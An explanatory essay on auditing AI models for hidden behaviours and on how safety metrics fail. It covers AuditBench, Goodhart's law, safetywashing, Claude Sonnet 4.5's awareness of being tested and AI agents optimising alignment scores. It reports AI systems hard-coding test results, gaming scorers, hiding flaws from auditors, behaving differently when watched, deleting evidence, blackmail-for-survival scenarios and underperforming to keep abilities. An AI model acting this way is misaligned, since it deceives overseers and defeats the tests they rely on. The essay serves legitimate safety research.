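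One lesson is that agents neglect good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. Scaffolding made such a difference because it tried many inputs, which the agents could have done themselves but mostly didn't.

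Tools can also distract agents. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries probed the target only about a third as often as the default agent, and in half of these runs they used their probes to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents that read them noticed a model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. But they recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. Petri could therefore be useful alongside other tools, despite its low average.

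Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to competitive programming. A judge who knew the answer could see that these were relevant, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

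The score therefore measures a tool and an agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, in which case the ranking of tools could change even if the tools stay the same. Ryan Greenblatt had raised a related problem in August 2025. A tool might greatly help an AI agent by saving it effort or pointing out something it would have missed, but barely help a human auditor, who could just try harder.

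### What did the scores change?

AuditBench's results were much less encouraging for interpretability than those of the earlier auditing game and the July experiments. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stricter concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points on both kinds of model.

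One commenter on *AuditBench*, who was already rather pessimistic about this kind of interpretability, said the result was in the worst tenth of outcomes they had expected. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but had not protected their internal activity, so white-box tools should have had an advantage. The commenter saw the result as meaningful evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another agreed but thought it was mostly evidence against the current best methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

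The reply is sensible, and there is another reason for caution. None of the 13 configurations let the agent search the target's training data. Searching that data was decisive in the original game, where sparse autoencoders helped mainly by leading auditors to the right documents. The two results may differ partly because the agent in AuditBench had no such documents to search.

Still, people changed their minds about interpretability after seeing the results of a shared test, which is what Marks had hoped a metric would do. Researchers learned more from comparing the four kinds of training and reading what the agents did with their tools than from the overall ranking. That work is closer to ordinary experimental science than to hill-climbing.

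Fabien Roger, another commenter on Marks's proposal, doubted that agents were needed. He thought most of the difficulty and value lay in building good model organisms. In his view, researchers could get a fair idea of how good a technique is by trying it on a model organism themselves, and he suspected that the blind audits of 2025 had produced no big surprises about how well techniques worked. Marks agreed that the models were the hard part. But he answered that auditing games could become a progress metric only with agents, since otherwise nobody could repeat them and a single researcher could not rerun one during a project.

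The tool-to-agent gap supports Marks here, because the quick checks were misleading. Roger could fairly respond that the checks were accurate about the tools and that the failures were Claude Haiku's. The answer depends on who will do the audits, since a tool is useless to a company whose auditing agents ignore it.

Roger also predicted that a technique would usually work against a given model either almost always or almost never. He therefore cared much less about a tool that moves an agent from 50 to 60 per cent than about one that "obviously helps a ton", and he expected progress to come from separate tricks that each solve part of the problem. In machine learning, by contrast, many small improvements add up, and progress on one benchmark tends to carry over to others. Marks said he probably took the continuous score more seriously, but might change his mind.

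The cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail mostly fit Roger's prediction. On the model sceptical of regulation, the default agent succeeded once in 16 attempts. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words) and 15 times with either of two scaffolded tools. Sparse autoencoders are an exception, with eight successes. The researchers picked these cases because a tool had made a difference, so the cases may exaggerate the pattern. But the sharp contrast between kinds of training also supports Roger's prediction. The tool that averaged 58 per cent succeeded almost every time on some models and helped little on others.

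### Raising the score

Researchers soon began to do what Marks had proposed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report their own hidden behaviours. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, across hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours, so that each model described its own when asked. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. They report that an agent with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of AuditBench audits, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best method and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. However, the current version of *AuditBench* gives scaffolded text completion 58.0 per cent, which would cut the lead to one point, well within the noise.

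Honesty steering, the worst performer in the table, has since improved greatly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83 to 91 per cent with a reworked version, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original on the same models. It attributes the improvement to better steering and new examples for finding the internal direction that corresponds to honesty. This supports the commenter's warning against dismissing a whole class of methods because its first implementations scored badly. However, the figures cover only document-trained models, which were the easier ones to begin with.

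*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* shows the same unevenness and suggests a reason for it. The method takes the difference between the flawed model's weights and the original model's, uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to split it into components ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. The hope is that this component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. If so, the resulting model has the flaw without the training to conceal it, and an auditor can ask the model about the flaw directly.

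This worked in 85 to 98 per cent of attempts on document-trained models and in 18 to 38 per cent on transcript-trained ones. It had the highest average of any tool on the benchmark, though it scored close to the baseline on half the models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same split. It also adds a black-box method that looks for words a flawed model has become more likely to produce than a reference model has. This method reaches similar scores without needing the original model.

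The success of the weight-difference method may depend on how the benchmark was built. Each of AuditBench's models has exactly one hidden behaviour, which the post calls a particularly favourable setting. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the behaviour and its concealment in separate adapters and then added them together, which could make the two easier to separate. The post's explanation is unproven, but a brief trial on the flawed model from the 2025 auditing game is consistent with it. The method found none of that model's 52 habits when it used only the strongest component. It found three when it used three components, and the investigating agent began to suspect reward models.

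Each of these methods may be useful, for instance to someone checking a modified model downloaded from a stranger. They also show how an average can reward specialisation. A tool that succeeded on every document-trained model and 28 per cent of the others would score 64 per cent, the highest of any tool, without making any progress on the models the benchmark's designers found hardest to audit.

### Model organisms and real misalignment

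Greenblatt doubted that the test models would resemble the systems he fears most, because present models are bad at keeping secrets and probing their behaviour usually exposes them. He does not expect such probing to work on the systems he fears. AuditBench's results partly support his view. Its best tools all question the model in elaborate ways, and under the stricter concealment they lost most of their advantage on transcript-trained models. They kept it on document-trained models, where the success rate of scaffolded text completion fell only from 86.6 to 82.6 per cent. The ranking of tools might therefore be different for a model that is better at hiding things.

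An earlier auditing game suggests how much the target matters. A team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on these models, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that were not doing this. The difference is a useful warning sign, but the adapter would also raise many false alarms.

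Replying to Greenblatt, Marks confirmed that good test models are painful to make. He estimated that the 2025 model had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, about 30 per cent of it spent getting the document training to work. He guessed that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. Even at that rate, 56 such models would take 84 to 168 person-months. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 by automating most of the process and giving each model a single behaviour instead of a general aim with many consequences.

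Because of that simplification, a high score on AuditBench may not show that a tool can find the aim behind a model's habits. Anthropic has released an open replication of the 2025 model, filling a gap Marks had named, and Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on it. The model disclosed two of its 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never that it was trying to please reward models. The adapter has one of the best scores on AuditBench, yet it missed the aim that three human teams had identified in the original game with the help of training data. A developer who relied on it might train away 16 bad habits and leave that aim intact.

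The 2025 model is not an ideal test either. Marks notes that some of its training documents more or less state what is wrong with it, and that so much unusual training made it less coherent than a realistic model. AuditBench's models may be too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, whereas a flaw that emerged throughout training could be more diffuse.

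Marks said it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from model organisms, since researchers might develop techniques that work only on them. He suggested auditing released models whose problems are already public, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. But nobody knows what else is wrong with such a model, so an auditor's new finding may be real or mistaken, and nobody can count the flaws that everyone has missed.

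Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried a method on both kinds of model in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random part of the adapter change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven of AuditBench's smaller models from the original model they were built from. Kane and colleagues had first filtered the candidates by how clearly they showed their supposed behaviour, a precaution other users of the benchmark might want to copy.

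They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. When they trained only 5 per cent of the adapter, this behaviour reached 64 per cent of its strength under full training. Two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. The method therefore works on at least one flaw that nobody put there on purpose. However, Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit, and an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. The answer key was also less certain than AuditBench's, because the researchers treated the two comparison behaviours as absent on the basis of an earlier large-scale search that found no prompts that produced them.

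## How can a safety metric measure the wrong thing?

Auditing scores would be subject to Goodhart's law even if researchers had plenty of realistic test models. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this collapse. The mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies.

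### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus some error, the top-scoring methods tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose researchers try 30 versions of an auditing tool on AuditBench's 56 models and publish the best one. Part of its lead is probably luck, so it will do less well on the next set of models. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about noise. The objection is reasonable, because noise makes the winner look better than it is but doesn't change the relationship between score and value.

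Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people saw the proxy working. For example, wind speed changes with height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails there. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes how the company tested a model it released in 2025, contains a possible example from alignment. Sonnet 4.5 flattered users much less than its predecessors, which is normally a good sign. But when a fictional user claimed that 10 per cent of Americans were short of vitamin D, the model put the figure at 25 to 40 per cent, and when the claim was 70 per cent, it answered 5 to 25 per cent. A test for flattery would probably count both answers as successes, although the model seems to have been disagreeing for the sake of it. Anthropic noted that this behaviour fits with the fall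 in flattery, but did not show that one caused the other.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign of the intended goal. For example, long answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A reward model could then learn to favour length, and a chatbot optimised against it would write longer answers that were no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this example and measures what happens when developers optimise heavily against a reward model.

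Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. The standard illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. o3's kernel is similar because the model achieved a fast time in a way the scorer's designers had not considered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found regular mathematical patterns in how optimisation goes wrong, but warns that these patterns may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

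### Picking the best of 100 methods

The case of pure noise is simple enough to calculate. Suppose researchers have 100 methods for making models safer. Each method has a true value V that nobody can observe, and these values follow a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two-thirds of the methods lie between −1 and 1. A test gives each method a score

S = V + error

where the error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and does not depend on V. The researchers adopt the method with the highest score.

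The best of the 100 methods has an expected true value of about 2.51. Scores are more spread out than true values, with a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the expected top score is 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). Only a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the variation in scores comes from real differences between methods, so a method with score S has an expected true value of S/(1 + σ²). Putting these together,

expected true value of the top scorer = 2.51/√(1 + σ²)

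If the error varies as much as the true values (σ = 1), the researchers end up with a method worth about 1.8 on average. If it varies three times as much (σ = 3), the average falls to about 0.8, compared with 0 for a method picked at random.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because the researchers can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In this example they would divide every score by 1 + σ², which leaves the ranking unchanged, but they would then know how much to expect from the winner.

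Normal errors rarely stray far from their average. Errors with heavy tails are usually small but occasionally enormous, as when a bug in the scoring program gives full marks to a useless method. For a crude version, suppose the test measures most methods perfectly, but each has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a bug that adds 10 points. This error also has a standard deviation of about 1, yet it does more damage than the normal one:

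| Error in the score | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| A 1 per cent chance of 10 extra points | 7.4 | 1.1 |

Testing more methods can also make the result worse. With 10 methods, the bug usually doesn't occur, and the winner's expected value is about 1.4. With 100, the bug probably occurs at least once, and the winner's expected value falls to 1.1. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, going from 10 methods to 100 would raise the winner's expected value from 1.1 to 1.8.

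*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows more generally that the damage depends on the tails of the distributions of errors and true values. With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly, so a higher score still tends to indicate a higher true value over a wide range. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative, and researchers would do better to choose a method with a good score than the one with the best.

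They also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors may have heavy tails. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no safety benchmark is likely to reach.

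### Is a bad metric worse than none?

Marks and Ngo both say that it is. The example shows that noise alone can't make this true. Whatever the errors are, a higher true value can only improve a method's chance of coming first. So as long as the errors don't depend on the true values, the winner is on average at least as good as a method chosen at random. Heavy-tailed errors can make the top scorer worse on average than the runners-up, but not worse than a random pick.

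The claim requires some further harm, which could arise if the score is most wrong about the worst methods. Suppose one of the 100 methods teaches a model to hide its flaws during tests instead of fixing them. Its true value might be −3, and it might get the highest score every time. Researchers who followed the score would then always adopt the worst method, and would do better choosing at random.

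A metric can also draw researchers away from better work. Suppose the test can only score a certain type of method, and methods of that type are worth 1 point less on average than the work researchers would otherwise do. With σ = 3, the winner's expected value falls from 0.8 to −0.2, slightly worse than choosing one of the neglected projects at random. With σ = 1, it would still be about 0.8, so a good enough test can make up for covering less valuable work. Ngo's worry about junior researchers who optimise other people's proxies is partly about this kind of loss.

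False confidence causes harm when someone acts on the score. In the noisiest case, the winning method scores 7.9 but its true value is 0.8. That gap hardly matters to a researcher choosing what to study next, but it could matter a great deal to a company that would have delayed a release if it had known how little the method does.

Finally, researchers without a metric seldom choose at random. Suppose experienced researchers can judge the same methods with an error of standard deviation 2. If they rely on their judgement alone, they choose a method worth 1.1 on average, compared with 0.8 if they rely on the test with σ = 3 alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, they do best by combining their judgement with the test score. Giving their judgement a little over twice the weight of the score raises the average to 1.3. So even a poor metric can improve the choice if researchers know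 how large its error is.

That is the main qualification to the view Marks and Ngo share. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) attributes the damage to applying metrics naively, which can distort a system in ways that undermine the original goal. A bad metric is worse than none when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. This is especially likely when careers depend on the score, as they came to in machine learning, or when nobody has measured the metric's error (σ), as in alignment.

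### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measured how capable a model was, and they tested this in *Safetywashing*. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Dan Hendrycks, who had promoted metrics for safety research two years earlier, contributed the idea.

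They first needed a single number for capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. A model's capability score is its total on the weighted combination:

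capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ the weights.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings and −100 per cent means opposite ones. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Some of their results were:

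| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a measure of alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
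| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to get around a model's rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models were better at recognising what is moral, but this didn't make them behave better in the games, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

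Calibration shows how a score can come to measure the wrong thing. A model is well calibrated if it is right 60 per cent of the time when it claims to be 60 per cent sure. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time,

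Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to its answers and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that assigns 100 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based on the first term alone.

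The Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy barely changes. Other benchmarks that track capability could also be used with the model held fixed, but Ren and colleagues argue that such conventions tend not to last. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers that are meant for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, among others, reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although those results had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

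A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure safety. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case TruthfulQA would measure something worthwhile that improves without help from safety researchers. But the high correlation does make a rising score weak evidence that safety research caused the rise. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Correlations from a sample of 26 models are also noisy. If two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard error of about 20 points, so the 40 per cent threshold is only about two standard errors from zero.

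The correlations may also have changed since 2024, because they depend on how developers train their models. Ren and colleagues recommended reassessing benchmarks regularly for this reason. Sycophancy is a likely example, since it grew with capability in their sample, but Anthropic found significantly less of it in Sonnet 4.5 than in its earlier, generally less capable models. A test can also stop working as models change. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasons relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models rarely show, so the company no longer considers the results meaningful.

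Finding so many poor metrics led Ren and colleagues to the opposite conclusion from Ngo's. They argued that "alignment theory", by which they meant long chains of verbal argument about what would help, had misled researchers, and they wanted to replace it with empirical measurement. For most of the areas they studied, they listed plausible arguments for and against working on the area, and found that these arguments predicted the correlations badly. Their study is therefore good evidence that intuition is a poor way to choose a metric, and that experienced researchers had already chosen many poor ones.

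### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations that tempt it to do something harmful. In one, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Every leading model misbehaved surprisingly often in the original versions of these tests. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set.

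However, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version and recorded such remarks in 16.6 per cent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its tasks but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests.

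Researchers can discard the runs in which the model mentions being tested and score the rest, but this only works if the model always mentions its suspicions. Anthropic therefore used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's internal features early in training with those in the final version. Features that respond to fake, fictional or machine-generated text were much more active on the test scenarios in the final version.

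The researchers then tried to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. They chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fictional scenario" or "undergoing testing", and pushed the activity the opposite way, one direction at a time, in 100 scenarios that invited misconduct. Without interference, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 5 per cent for most directions and reached 8 or 9 per cent at most. Pushing on ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect probably didn't come just from disrupting the model.

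In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally it refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour. If Anthropic had trained it to stop remarking on tests, the remarks would have disappeared but the effect might have remained, an example of causal Goodhart.

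The often quoted figure of about 8 per cent may be too high, for the same reason as the top score in the worked example. It is the highest of 14 noisy results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the push to make its effects visible. It could also be too low, because the model may have retained some awareness. The chosen directions might include something related to ethics as well as to testing, which Anthropic thinks is less likely but can't rule out.

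Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 appears to be real on two of the three sets of scenarios. On a set of 50 about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 only a few per cent of the time even with its evaluation awareness suppressed. On a set about financial crimes, suppression left Sonnet 4.5's rate at zero. On the remaining set of 100 scenarios, the tests could have measured little besides evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them, and a sample of 100 can't distinguish 11 per cent from 8 or 9. These scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so a score of zero was less impressive than it looked.

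Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, it mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own aims. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise cautions that the results do not suggest secret misalignment. But whether or not a model means to deceive, a developer can't tell how often it will misbehave in real use from a test in which it acts differently.

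Anthropic soon had to give up part of this measure. It withheld the full results on blackmail and similar scenarios for its smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Haiku had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three families of scenario, so the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* lists evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigates, alongside sycophancy and sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still includes tests in unusual and extreme scenarios, the kind that Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to recognise as tests.

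### Blind spots

A commenter on Marks's auditing proposal raised an objection that better statistics can't answer. Even if an audit found every planted flaw, the commenter would hesitate to conclude that a new model that passed was aligned. If the model were working against its auditors, it would probably exploit whatever they failed to measure. The commenter suggested, for example, that dangerous thinking could take a form that current interpretability tools don't detect.

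Ordinary measurement error is as likely to hide a good model's merits as a bad model's faults, and researchers can reduce it by testing more. Adding items to the test does not remove a blind spot, however, and when models exploit one, the error is largest for the worst models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme mathematical case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad options, but its tail is thickest for the bad ones. As the optimisation gets stronger, the true value of the selected option falls without limit.

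Anthropic describes a simpler way for a test to miss a problem. A model could insert a security hole into roughly one in a million of the programs it writes. If testers asked it for 52,000 programs, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing at least one hole. Across a billion customer requests, the model would insert about a thousand holes.

The objection is more serious if models have aims to hide and can find the gaps in a test. The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 is mixed. When the UK AI Security Institute asked it to classify situations as tests or real use, it did no better than earlier models. But Apollo Research found that it sometimes deliberately did badly on a test when the context implied that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. That exploits the measurement, although the setting was artificial.

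The objection doesn't clearly favour expert judgement over metrics, because a model that can deceive a scoring program may also deceive a researcher who reads its answers. But a standard test stays the same while people use it, which is a weakness an investigator can avoid. Descriptions of the test can end up in training data, and developers can train on very similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with its 100 scenarios. AI agents that carry out alignment research could also learn the test's gaps. Researchers can keep some tests secret and replace others, but they then lose some of the comparability over time that made a shared score attractive.

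## What happened when AI agents optimised an alignment metric?

In 2026 Anthropic gave alignment metrics to teams of AI agents and let them raise the scores with little supervision. Such a team can try hundreds of ideas in a few days, so it can optimise a metric much harder than a few people could in the same time. Anthropic's two studies, published in April and August, are together the most direct test so far of running alignment research with measurable targets.

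### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and their feedback will then contain mistakes they can't see. Researchers imitate this situation with two models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The outcome can range from the stronger model copying the weak model's mistakes to it doing as well as if every label had been correct.

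The score for this problem is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right, its student 75 per cent and the fully supervised student 80 per cent. The teacher's student has recovered 15 points of a 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

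PGR is a single number that researchers can calculate without human judges, and existing methods scored low on it, so it meets several of the Center for AI Safety's requirements for a good metric. But researchers can calculate it only when they know the correct answers, and they use it to study situations in which nobody does. A method with a high PGR is useful for alignment only if it also works in those situations.

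### From 0.23 to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to teach a four-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at most 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. They shared their findings and code, and a remote server returned the PGR for any predictions they submitted. The researchers pointed each agent in a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

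Many of the methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another corrected the teacher's labels using the student's initial predictions and an estimate of how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, and scored 0.78.

The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning published ones. Still, few laboratories could hire people to try so many ideas for $18,000.

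The vague directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. Agents without directions reached almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Agents in both the April and August studies sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the cases they caught. Even without gaming, the April score would probably have been inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Performance on new problems is therefore better evidence of what the agents had discovered.

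### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. Its PGR on code was 0.47, about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

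The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this was the label-correcting method that scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method. So nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 helps a production model.

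One unsuccessful trial isn't strong evidence that the approach fails at scale. The method requires the student model to favour one answer fairly clearly before training, and Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring those preferences was too simple, because the model had to choose A or B without reasoning first. But they concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. They recommended that future agents work on several datasets at once and that researchers test the results on new ones.

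### Ten failures and several tests for each

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed this advice. Its agents trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

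Here too the score was the share of a gap closed, but the target was a perfect result instead of a fully supervised student:

share closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each. This makes it hard to score well while neglecting a benchmark. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent, which would fall to zero if it made no progress on the third.

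Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and tested the winning methods with Petri, an auditing program that also featured in AuditBench. Petri generates its own scenarios and tests the model in conversations of several turns.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the improvement on the hidden benchmarks persisted. The methods also made the models safer in almost all the Petri comparisons.

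The researchers tested whether using several benchmarks was responsible by running a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that it did worse than no training. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods barely changed the average score on the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

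The prompt-injection experiment also shows that a single hidden test can be misleading. The method that failed on two familiar benchmarks closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on the hidden one. Anyone who had checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

### How much safer were the models?

The agents' score was a good guide to the Petri results only up to a point. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the successful methods by score and ran 100 audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

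| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

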